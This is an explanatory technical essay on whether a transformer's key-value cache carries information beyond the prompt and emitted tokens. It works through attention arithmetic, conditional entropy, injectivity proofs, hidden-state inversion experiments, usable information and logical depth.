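# Whether a transformer's key-value cache carries information beyond the prompt and emitted tokens

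## How a transformer generates text with a key-value cache

A transformer is the neural-network design behind most current large language models. It continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token it processes, the network computes two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. It uses these when processing later tokens through attention, the only operation that moves data from one position in the text to another. Software that runs these models usually keeps the keys and values in memory, in a key-value cache, because recomputing them for each new token would be slow.

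Most descriptions of the cache come from engineering, where it is a way to speed up generation by using more memory. Some researchers and writers treat it as closer to a working memory, holding results that the model never outputs. The disagreement bears on the practical question of whether someone who has read every token a model took in or emitted has seen everything that shapes the next one.

### One decoding step

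Suppose the text so far is "Fido is a", an example from the blogger nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, and each word is one token. The model has processed "Fido" and "is", and now it processes "a".

The model first looks up the token's embedding in a table that holds one vector for each entry in its vocabulary. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, the embedding is 2,560 numbers long. It is the first state of the residual stream, the vector at one token position that each layer reads and adds to. Gemma 3-4B has 34 layers. Each contains an attention block, which brings in data from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each block adds its update to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, and the sum goes on to the next block. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, describes this as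 a small but crucial detail.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the attention block in full. Leaving out the labels for layers, and writing $n_p$ for the residual stream at position $p$ after a rescaling step, the block computes three vectors:

$$q_p = R_p W_q n_p \qquad k_p = R_p W_k n_p \qquad v_p = W_v n_p$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are weights, which training sets and generation never changes. $R_p$ is a rotation that depends only on the position number, and it lets attention take account of how far apart two tokens are. The block then compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including its own, and mixes the values accordingly:

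$$s_{pj} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \alpha_{pj} = \frac{e^{s_{pj}}}{\sum_{i \le p} e^{s_{pi}}} \qquad o_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, which is 256 in Gemma 3-4B. If, for example, the scores $s$ at "a" are 2 for "Fido" and 0 for both "is" and "a" itself, the weights $\alpha$ are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output $o$ consists mostly of the value vector from "Fido". So a position's key determines which later queries match it, and its value is what those later positions receive. Each layer runs several such units, called heads, in parallel. Another matrix combines their outputs, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP then adds its own output, and the next layer begins.

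After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at "a" into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, in which "dog" should have a high probability. The software either draws a token at random from this distribution or takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. The chosen token is an emitted token, and the software feeds it back in as the next input, starting again at the embedding table. Many models emit long stretches of reasoning that the product hides from its user, and those tokens count as emitted too.

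The emitted token and the cache therefore pass from one step to the next. When the software picks "dog", the cache has entries for three tokens. "Dog" gets entries only when the model processes it.

### Why old keys and values stay valid

The sums above run only over positions $j \le p$. This restriction, called causal masking, makes the cache possible. At the first layer, the key and value of "Fido" depend only on "Fido" and its position. What the first layer adds to the residual stream at "is" depends on "Fido" and "is", so the second-layer key at "is" depends on those two tokens. At every higher layer too, the keys and values at a position depend only on tokens up to that position. Appending "dog", or any other token, therefore leaves the stored keys and values unchanged. Without the mask, a new token would alter the attention output at all earlier positions, and the stored keys and values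 would be out of date from the second layer upward.

The drawback is that the model can't revise what it computed at "Fido" once the text turns out to be about a submarine. It can only put the correction at a later position.

The cache holds only keys and values. The model does not store queries, because it uses the query at a position only while processing that position. It also discards the MLP's intermediate activations.

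nostalgebraist pictures the keys and values as blocks of memory, one block per layer, with one cell per position. Processing a token means going through the blocks in order and, at each one, writing to the token's own cell and then reading all cells up to that point. During generation this looks wasteful. When the model starts on "a", the late-layer cells for "Fido" and "is" are already full of heavily processed material, yet the early layers working on "a" have no access to them. An early layer reads early results and a late layer reads late ones.

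The rule exists so that, when the whole text is known in advance, the model can process all positions at once, one layer at a time. No position has to wait for another to get through all its layers. Training relies on this, and so does prefill, the first phase of answering a prompt, in which the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache with their keys and values. In the next phase, decoding, the model generates new tokens one at a time, and each processed token adds its own keys and values to the cache. According to nostalgebraist, parallel and sequential processing are literally the same computation done in a different order. This is true mathematically, but real hardware rounds its results, and the rounding can depend on the order of operations.

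If a model answers a 1,000-token prompt with 500 tokens, it runs 1,499 positions through its layers when it uses a cache, because it processes the prompt once and then each emitted token except the last. Without a cache, it has to process the whole text again for every new token, first 1,000 positions, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, for a total of 624,750. This amounts to rebuilding the cache at every step by recomputing the keys and values from the same tokens. Apart from rounding, the recomputed keys and values are the same, and so are the next-token distributions.

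### Entropy and conditional entropy

Asking whether the cache contains information "beyond" the tokens calls for some measure of information. The standard one is entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a variable is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has only about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. Conditional entropy, written $H(Y \mid X)$, is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after learning $X$.

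Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and fills a page with a thousand copies of the letter H or T, depending on the result. The page takes up 8,000 bits as plain text, but its entropy is 1 bit because there are only two equally likely pages. Given the result of the toss, its conditional entropy is zero. Anything that a fixed rule computes from $X$ likewise has zero conditional entropy given $X$, however long and intricate it is.

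Conditional entropy also depends on what one conditions on. If two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ records whether they match, someone who saw both coins knows $Y$, but someone who saw only one still has a full bit of uncertainty about it. Similarly, a reader of a model's output can see all or only some of the processed tokens, which are all the tokens the model has read or emitted in a run. The visible text is the part that a given reader can see at a given moment. It may be small for a user who gets the answer without the reasoning.

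### Eighteen bits against a million

Nobody would argue about the cache if it were about as large as the text. It is vastly larger. Qasim and colleagues give the size for Gemma 3-4B, which stores four keys and four values per layer for each token:

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

For each token, the model caches four key vectors and four value vectors in every layer. Multiplying these eight vectors by the number of layers, the count of numbers in each vector, and the bits per number gives about 1.1 million bits per token.

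Identifying a token takes far fewer bits than storing its cache entry. Picking one token from a vocabulary requires at most the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary's size. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives that size as 262,000 where it describes the tokenizer and 256,000 in a table caption, but either figure works out to about 18 bits. A token that the preceding text makes predictable has a lower entropy than that. Each token's cache entry is some 62,000 times as large as an 18-bit identifier.

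A token's cache entries can take up less memory in long texts. In 29 of its 34 layers, Gemma 3-4B attends only to a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, so the software can drop a token's entries in those layers once the window has moved past it. The entries in the other five layers remain and take up 20,480 bytes, about 9,000 times the size of the token's ID.

The gap remains in newer models. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), Gemma 4 31B has 50 sliding-window layers, with 16 keys and 16 values of 256 numbers each, and 10 layers that read the whole context, with 4 keys and 4 values of 512 numbers each. By the same formula, a new token adds roughly 900,000 bytes to the cache, while identifying a token in a vocabulary of a million entries would take only 20 bits.

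The paper also shows that a cache's size can overstate how much information it holds. In the 10 whole-context layers of Gemma 4, keys and values largely duplicate each other, and a request of 32,768 tokens takes up 2.50 GiB in the ordinary cache. The paper's method stores the shared part once, which reduces this to 1.67 GiB without loss. Storage size is only an upper limit on entropy, and the actual entropy may be much lower. Comparing the size of the cache with that of the emitted token still shows how much computed material would be lost if only the token survived a step.

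### Two claims about the cache

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lunt argued that language models are badly suited to deep thinking, partly because the model runs afresh for each token with its intermediate states "completely wiped". Lunt compared this to solving a hard problem while having to stop every ten seconds, write down one word, and forget everything about the problem except the words written so far.

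Commenters objected that each layer can read what earlier positions computed in the layers below. Lunt replied that some inputs may come from a cache, "but that's just a performance optimization". One participant agreed that the cache is in a sense "just" an optimisation, because the computations are deterministic in theory (though not always in practice) and one could redo them for every previous token as long as the tokens are still there. But the participant did not think this was enough to rescue Lunt's argument. By the end, Lunt had stopped arguing that information is lost and objected instead that the network has to repeat computation.

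With a cache, the keys and values from every earlier position are still available when the next token arrives, except in sliding-window layers. Without one, the software recomputes them before the new token needs them, so "wiped" is the wrong word for what a transformer does. Lunt has a stronger case on a smaller matter, the MLP's intermediate numbers, which later tokens can't access. But those numbers are a fixed function of the MLP's input, and the MLP adds its output to the residual stream, from which the next layer computes its keys and values.

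Qasim and colleagues make a more careful version of the optimisation claim. They write that the cache "provides a speed advantage but carries no additional information", meaning no information beyond the residual stream. Fixed matrices produce the keys and values from the residual stream, so the conditional entropy of the cache given the residual stream is zero. To show that the cache also carries no information beyond the tokens, one must add that the tokens determine the residual stream.

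In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that "Transformers are stateful within a conversation!" They call it a common misconception that language models have no persistent state between tokens, and describe the cache as a hidden state that lasts through the conversation. They credit the writer known as Janus, whose post on information flow in transformers they summarised in a document for the model they tested. Their argument is based on the architecture, in which value vectors carry information from the residual stream at earlier positions to later ones at every layer. A model commenting on its own earlier output could therefore draw on the internal states behind that output as well as its words. Whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

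vgel and colleagues have experimental evidence as well, which the accompanying paper by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), *Latent Introspection*, reports in detail. They altered the internal states from which the model computed its cache for an earlier part of a conversation, left the text as it was, and found that the model's later answers shifted. This shows that later positions can pick up content that the words do not supply. It does not show how often they do so in an ordinary run, where nobody has tampered with anything.

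The two camps disagree less about the mechanics than their slogans suggest. vgel and colleagues accept that a provider may discard the cache and recompute it, and say this makes no difference to the model. The LessWrong participant who called the cache "just" an optimisation was defending the view that later tokens can use earlier results. Much of the disagreement is about what "information" means. People who call the cache redundant mean what remains uncertain to someone who already has the tokens and the weights, which is conditional entropy. Those who call it a channel mean results that the network has already computed and a later step can read, whether or not an onlooker could derive them from the text.

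## Why the tokens determine the cache, and the cache determines the tokens

The tokens determine the residual stream, and therefore the cache, which takes only a short proof to show. For practically all weights, the cache also determines the tokens, though this is less obvious.

### From tokens to cache

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ be the tokens that the model has run through its layers, which excludes the newest emitted token until the model processes it. Let $h_p^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at position $p$ after $\ell$ layers. We can prove by induction on $\ell$ that, for given weights, $h_p^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_p$. The base case is $\ell = 0$, and the inductive step shows that if the claim holds after $\ell$ layers, it also holds after $\ell + 1$.

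After zero layers, $h_p^{(0)}$ is the embedding of $x_p$, plus a fixed vector for the position in some models, such as GPT-2, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after $\ell$ layers at every position up to $p$. The next layer computes the query at $p$ from $h_p^{(\ell)}$, and the key and value at each position $j \le p$ from $h_j^{(\ell)}$ and the position number. All of these are therefore functions of $x_1, \dots, x_p$. The attention weights, the mix of values and the MLP's update are fixed arithmetic on those vectors, and the causal mask excludes everything after $p$. So $h_p^{(\ell+1)}$ is a function of $x_1, \dots, x_p$ too.

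That covers prefill, but in decoding the model reads the earlier keys and values from memory, so the proof needs a second induction, over positions. The base case holds because the first position reads no earlier entries. For the inductive step, suppose the stored entries for positions 1 to $p-1$ match those prefill would have produced. Then the computation at $p$ has the same inputs as in prefill, so it adds the same entries.

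So the whole cache $C$ is a function of the tokens, and knowing the tokens leaves no uncertainty about it:

$$C = f(x) \qquad H(C \mid x) = 0$$

The numbers in the cache may have endless digits in exact arithmetic, but there are only as many possible caches as possible texts, so the entropy is well defined. Let $Y$ be anything one might want to predict, such as the next token or whether the final answer will be correct. The conditional mutual information $I(C; Y \mid x)$ is the amount by which learning $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $x$. It can't exceed the uncertainty about $C$ itself:

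$$I(C; Y \mid x) \le H(C \mid x) = 0$$

A predictor with the tokens, the weights and unlimited computing time can compute the cache itself, so giving it the cache does not help.

The proof makes four assumptions. The weights must be the same ones that filled the cache. The tokens must be the same and have the same positions, because each key depends on its position through the rotation $R_p$. No one can have edited the internal states, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did in their experiment, or deleted text while keeping cache entries computed from it. The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding can make two runs over the same text differ slightly.

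### A running mean

In a toy model whose tokens are numbers, the first layer has one attention head. The head weights every position so far equally, so its output is the mean of the tokens up to that point. It writes this mean into a slot of the residual stream that nothing else uses. The second layer's value matrix copies the slot, so the second-layer cache holds the running means. For the text 7, 5, 9, they are 7, 6 and 7.

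The text never states the 6. A reader of the text can still work it out, because the tokens fix it.

The tokens can also be recovered from the means. The first mean, 7, is the first token. Two tokens with a mean of 6 add up to 12, so the second token is $2 \times 6 - 7 = 5$. Three tokens with a mean of 7 add up to 21, so the third is $3 \times 7 - 2 \times 6 = 9$. This takes all three means, because the last one alone would also fit 5, 7, 9 or 7, 7, 7.

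### Generating without the cache

Qasim and colleagues tested this on six open models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in simple terms." and had it generate 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways. Generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

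This test used only one prompt and 30 tokens per model, and greedy decoding hides small numerical differences because only the top-scoring token counts. The test could easily have missed a rare disagreement, but if later steps had relied heavily on something absent from the tokens, a disagreement would probably have appeared. Qasim and colleagues also tested the five models without sliding windows on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark where the task is to pick the sensible continuation. Each model gave the same answers with the cache as with recomputation.

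Gemma 3-4B failed that second test. Its accuracy fell from 49.2% with the cache to 25.0% without it, which is chance level for four options. Qasim and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's sliding-window layers, which need position tracking and masking that the recomputation skipped. If that is right, the recomputation ran a different function from the original model, and the drop is no evidence of extra content in the cache. The induction still works with a sliding window, because the window is a fixed rule. The sliding-window explanation isn't fully convincing, though, because Gemma had passed the 30-token test and HellaSwag items are only a few sentences long, far short of the 1,024-token window. A bug in the recomputation code would also fit the result.

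Two further results in the paper are weaker evidence than they appear. In one test, Qasim and colleagues recorded the residual stream entering each layer, applied the key and value matrices to it, and compared the products with the cached entries. The difference was exactly zero in every full-attention layer. But the test repeats the multiplication that produced the cached entries, so it checks the software and could hardly have refuted the theory.

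For the other result, Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M on "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced its residual stream with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra". Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distribution and that of the Australia run was exactly zero, meaning the two distributions were identical. They take this as confirmation that the residual stream is the model's complete state. But any standard transformer would give the same zero because of its architecture: once the whole stream has been swapped, the higher layers receive nothing from the France question and repeat the Australia run. Qasim and colleagues partly concede this when they attribute the exact result to the same weights processing the continuation.

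### Can one stored vector serve every layer?

Qasim and colleagues use the redundancy of the cache to save memory. Their method, KV-Direct, stores one residual-stream vector for each old token and recomputes the keys and values when a later token needs them. They state that a single vector serves all layers. On Gemma 3-4B, this would cut the memory per token from 139,264 bytes to 5,120.

Their own equations don't support this. They compute each layer's keys and values from the residual stream at that layer, and the residual stream changes at every layer, so it matters which vector the software keeps.

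If the software keeps the embedding, it could just as well keep the 18-bit token ID, because the embedding is a row in a table that the ID can look up. But to compute the keys at layer 20 from the embedding, the software has to run that token and all the tokens before it through the first 19 layers again. Qasim and colleagues count one matrix multiplication and one normalisation per token per layer, which leaves out the attention and MLP steps in between.

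A vector from a middle layer doesn't solve the problem either. Given such vectors for all positions, the software can run the remaining layers and obtain the next-token distribution, as the paper's proposition on the residual stream correctly states. But to predict the token after that, it has to run the new token from its embedding through the lower layers. This requires the earlier tokens' lower-layer keys and values, which no fixed matrix can recover from the residual stream higher up.

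The software could keep one vector per layer, but on Gemma 3-4B that would take $34 \times 5{,}120 = 174{,}080$ bytes per token, more than the cache those vectors would replace.

KV-Direct's prototype recomputes everything at each step, and its speed comparison times only the final calculation of keys and values from residual vectors. These results support rebuilding the cache from the tokens, but not the 27-fold saving.

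### From the cache back to the tokens

In the toy model, the cached means were enough to recover the text. A real transformer might seem more likely to lose information about the text, because attention blends many values into one and normalisation discards a vector's length.

There is a simple argument that the text can be recovered from the full cache. In a model that encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, the first-layer value at a position depends only on the token there. Someone with the weights can therefore compute this value for every vocabulary entry and find the entry that matches each cached value. This fails only if two entries have exactly the same first-layer value, and even then their keys may distinguish them.

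Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove something stronger. They show that the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, is almost surely enough to identify the entire text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Writing $r(s; \theta)$ for this final vector, where $s$ is the text and $\theta$ the weights, they prove that with probability one

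$$s \neq s' \implies r(s; \theta) \neq r(s'; \theta)$$

for all texts up to a fixed maximum length. The probability is over the random initial weights, which must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. The result still holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The running mean gives an idea of why this works. Suppose the head gives the three tokens weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1, instead of a third each. The texts 7, 5, 9 and 5, 7, 9 then produce the same final output only if

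$$7w_1 + 5w_2 = 5w_1 + 7w_2$$

which means $w_1 = w_2$. On a chart with $w_1$ on one axis and $w_2$ on the other, this is a line. Every other pair of texts collides on a line of its own or not at all. With a finite vocabulary there are finitely many pairs, and finitely many lines can't fill a plane, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range miss all of them with probability one. Equal weighting happens to lie on many of these lines at once, and that is why the last mean was ambiguous.

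In a real transformer the collision sets are curved, so Nikolaou and colleagues need a more general fact. They show that the final vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They apply this to the squared distance between the final vectors of two texts. To rule out "zero everywhere", they only have to find one setting of the weights that separates the two texts:

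- If the texts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers, so that the final vector is just the embedding plus a position vector, and choose different vectors for the two cases.
- If the texts differ only earlier on, they set one head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first point of difference and copies what it finds there.

Each pair of texts therefore collides only on a set of volume zero, and a finite union of such sets still has volume zero.

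Training could in principle push the weights into one of these sets. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by looking at how much a gradient-descent step expands or shrinks small volumes in the space of weights. This factor is also an analytic function of the weights, and it isn't zero when all the weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set of volume zero. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a small region but can't flatten it to zero volume. The trained weights therefore still have a probability density, so they avoid the collisions with probability one.

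The theorem is about the residual stream. Nikolaou and colleagues mention the cache only as something an attacker might obtain. The first-layer lookup is enough to recover the tokens from the full cache.

### Looking for collisions

A theorem about random weights in exact arithmetic might not apply to trained models. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were within $10^{-6}$ of each other, and found no collisions in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

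In a second search, they looked where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. For Gemma 3-1B, this comes to about 343 billion pairs. They again found no collisions in either Gemma 3-1B or GPT-2 Small, but these searches covered a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

### Reading the text out of the hidden states

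Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the residual stream at one layer for every position. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the text to recover is "a b". The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs each candidate through the model up to the chosen layer and compares the result with the recorded state. Only "a" matches. SIPIT then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", compares their states at the second position with the recorded one, and keeps "a b". For $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, this takes at most $T|V|$ trials, whereas trying whole texts would take up to $|V|^T$.

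SIPIT saves time by using gradient descent to choose which candidate to test next. It adjusts a vector in embedding space to bring the model's output closer to the recorded state, then tests the nearest token it hasn't ruled out. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Ten of the prompts were random token strings, so it could not have relied on guessing plausible English. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds.

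Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code and recovered 100 out of 100 ten-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method chooses a token only once, at the end of each search. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and 97.5% after they doubled the number of search steps and raised the number of candidates from 2,000 to 10,000. Most of the errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. The wider search fixed most of these errors, so the tokens were still identifiable from the states and the narrower search had missed them. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover. They therefore recommend treating hidden states as being as sensitive as the original text.

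Both sets of experiments used the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues say the last vector alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### Where the way back fails

A collision is easy to build by hand by giving two vocabulary entries identical embeddings. Swapping one for the other then changes nothing in the residual stream or the cache, so nobody can tell from the cache which one the text contained. Random initialisation and ordinary training would produce such a match with probability zero.

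Coarse rounding can also merge states that were different. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, works out how much rounding is safe. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two texts in a set. If every vector moves by less than $m/2$, no two can meet. Rounding each of a vector's $d$ numbers to the nearest multiple of $\delta$ moves the vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so there are no collisions as long as

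$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has $d = 4{,}096$, and its closest pair after the last layer was 0.620 apart, so rounding with a step below about 0.0097 cannot make any two of those 100,000 prompts collide. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions among the sampled prompts at the models' normal precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights seems to do less harm. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT still recovered every token it was tested on.

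On real hardware, the last vector can't be unique for every long text. In Gemma 3-4B it consists of 2,560 numbers, or 40,960 bits at 16 bits each. At 18 bits per token, there are more possible texts of 2,276 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those texts must share a vector. This limit doesn't apply to the full cache, because it grows by far more than 18 bits with every token.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Developers often clip gradients and use low-precision arithmetic, in which the weights can take only finitely many values, and Von Strauss places both practices outside the guarantee. For a deployed model, then, the evidence that the last vector identifies the text is that searches have found no collisions, as the theorem gives reason to expect. The first-layer lookup relies on far fewer assumptions, and anyone with the weights can check it by computing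 one table.

If the four assumptions hold and no two vocabulary entries share their first-layer keys and values, then $H(C \mid x) = 0$ and $H(x \mid C) = 0$. Writing the joint entropy in two ways gives

$$H(x) + H(C \mid x) = H(x, C) = H(C) + H(x \mid C)$$

and therefore $H(C) = H(x)$: the tokens and the full cache carry the same information. The million or so bits that Gemma 3-4B caches for each token therefore add at most about 18 bits of entropy.

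## How a computed result can be useful without being new information

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty left to a predictor with unlimited computation, which no real predictor has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would break the cipher, but someone who can't break it learns nothing from them.

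### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited predictor with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that someone is able to use. Each predictor $f$ takes some side information $x$, or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The predictive entropy of $Y$ given $X$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

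The term in brackets is a penalty for having put too little probability on the actual outcome: 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a half, 2 bits for a quarter. The formula averages the penalty over all cases and takes the lowest average that the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the amount by which $X$ lowers that average:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

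The family must include predictors that ignore $X$, so the gain is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, both quantities reduce to their Shannon versions.

Shannon information obeys the data processing inequality, $I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$ for any function $t$, so computing on data can never make it more informative. However, computation can increase usable information. For example, anyone with unlimited time could decrypt a text encrypted with RSA, a public-key cipher, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same Shannon information about, say, the text's topic. But a language-processing program can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version and plenty from the plain text.

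### The parity of 20 bits

Let $X$ be 20 fair coin tosses written as 0s and 1s, and let $Y$ be their parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Without $X$, the uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit. A predictor with unlimited computation can count the 1s in $X$, so $X$ gives it 1 bit about $Y$. A stored copy of the parity, $Z$, also gives it 1 bit on its own.

Now restrict the family to logistic predictors. These multiply each input by a fixed weight, add the products and a constant, and turn the sum into a probability:

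$$f[x](1) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Flipping one toss always flips the parity, but half the time from 0 to 1 and half the time from 1 to 0, depending on the other 19. A weight on that toss therefore moves the prediction the wrong way as often as the right way. The proof starts with all weights and the constant at zero, where the predictor always predicts 50% and has a penalty of 1 bit. The slope of the average penalty in the direction of $w_i$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(\tfrac{1}{2} - Y)\,x_i]$, which is zero because the parity is independent of any single toss. The slope in the direction of $b$ is also zero. The average penalty is a convex function of the weights and the constant, so a point with zero slope is its minimum. The best logistic predictor therefore has an average penalty of 1 bit, whether or not it is given the tosses.

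With $Z$ as the input, a weight of 20 and a constant of −10 give the right answer a probability of 0.99995, for a log loss of about 0.00007 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y)$ is 1 bit.

What the cache adds to the text is a slightly different quantity, because the predictor has the text in any case. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the formula for a representation and a baseline. With the cache $C$ as the representation and the tokens $x$ as the baseline, it reads

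$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y \mid x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid x) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid x, C)$$

The Shannon version of this quantity is zero, since the tokens determine the cache. In the parity example, with the tosses as the text and $Z$ as the cache, the usable version depends on the predictor:

| Predictor | Bits about $Y$ from the tosses | From the stored parity | From the stored parity, given the tosses |
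|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A network may also store a wrong result. If $Z$ matches the true parity 90% of the time, the best logistic predictor assigns the stored value 90% probability and has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so the gain falls to 0.53 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which can be negative when the predictor would have done better without its input. Here the value is +0.85 bits when the stored parity is right and −2.32 bits when it is wrong.

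### Four observers

Suppose a model reads the 20 tosses, one token each, and its residual stream holds their parity after layer 20. The keys and values of layer 21 can then store that parity. How useful the stored parity is depends on the observer.

A reader can find the parity of twenty digits by counting for a few seconds, so the cache offers little help there. A list of sixty chess moves also determines the final position, but most readers couldn't say where the bishops stand without replaying the game. A cached description of the board would save them the replay, but someone would have to decode it for them, because the raw cache holds tens of thousands of numbers per token. For a reader who doesn't have the weights, the cache also carries information in Shannon's sense about what this particular network computes.

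An auditor with the text and the weights can rebuild the cache. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens on Gemma 3-4B, which a single data-centre chip can do in well under a second. A stored copy saves the auditor that work but adds no information. The hard part is interpreting the cache, whether stored or rebuilt. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) draws a related distinction between two reasons a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can fail. The reasoning may contain no information about the output, or the monitor may lack the capacity to extract it. An auditor who has all the tokens and the weights faces only the second problem.

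A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal vectors. At some layers, the cache can hold the result in a form that a linear probe can read. First-layer entries depend only on their own token and position, so with two possible tokens, any weighted sum of them is a constant plus a weight for each toss. A linear probe on the entire first-layer cache is thus a logistic predictor on the raw tosses, and it gets 0 bits about the parity. If the same kind of probe gets 1 bit from layer 21, the layers in between have done a computation that the probe could not. But a linear probe's failure at some layer doesn't show that the parity hasn't been computed by then. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can encode a property in a highly nonlinear form that linear predictors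 can't use.

At a later position, the model receives the text only as cached entries and its own current token. A single attention head at layer 21 can fetch the stored parity, which leaves 13 of Gemma 3-4B's 34 layers to use it. Without the stored result, the later position would have to compute the parity from the entries for the separate tosses in its remaining layers. That may well be feasible for parity, because one head can average the tosses and an MLP can then tell odd counts from even ones. A result that takes many dependent steps may not fit in those layers, in which case the position can get it only from the cache. The weights are also fixed, so the "family" here is one function, and the stored parity helps only if training has produced a head that fetches it.

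### Measuring the work saved

Usable information gives the stored parity 1 bit whether computing it took 19 additions or a year. An older idea measures the work. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines the logical depth of an object by the running times of the programs that could have produced it. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a universal computer running a random program outputs $x$, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. The object is $t$-deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

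$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

With $b = 10$, fast programs account for less than a thousandth of the probability. A string of coin tosses is shallow, because a program that contains the string prints it at once. A string of zeros is shallow too, because a short loop prints it. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the known short programs for them are slow, though nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible.

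Bennett meant depth as a measure of a message's value. In a passage from his original paper, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints, he attributes that value to "buried redundancy", meaning things the receiver could have worked out alone but only with considerable effort. This description fits the cache well, and the relevant version of depth is that of one string given another. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) connects this version, under certain assumptions, to the number of steps needed to derive a conclusion from stored premises.

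Depth is less useful as a measurement. Running the model gives only an upper bound on the depth of a cache given the tokens and weights, because a shortcut might exist, and *Feasible Depth* notes that Bennett's measure is not computable. Depth also fails to capture the parity example. A program can always print a single bit directly, so one bit is never deep, even if it was hard to find.

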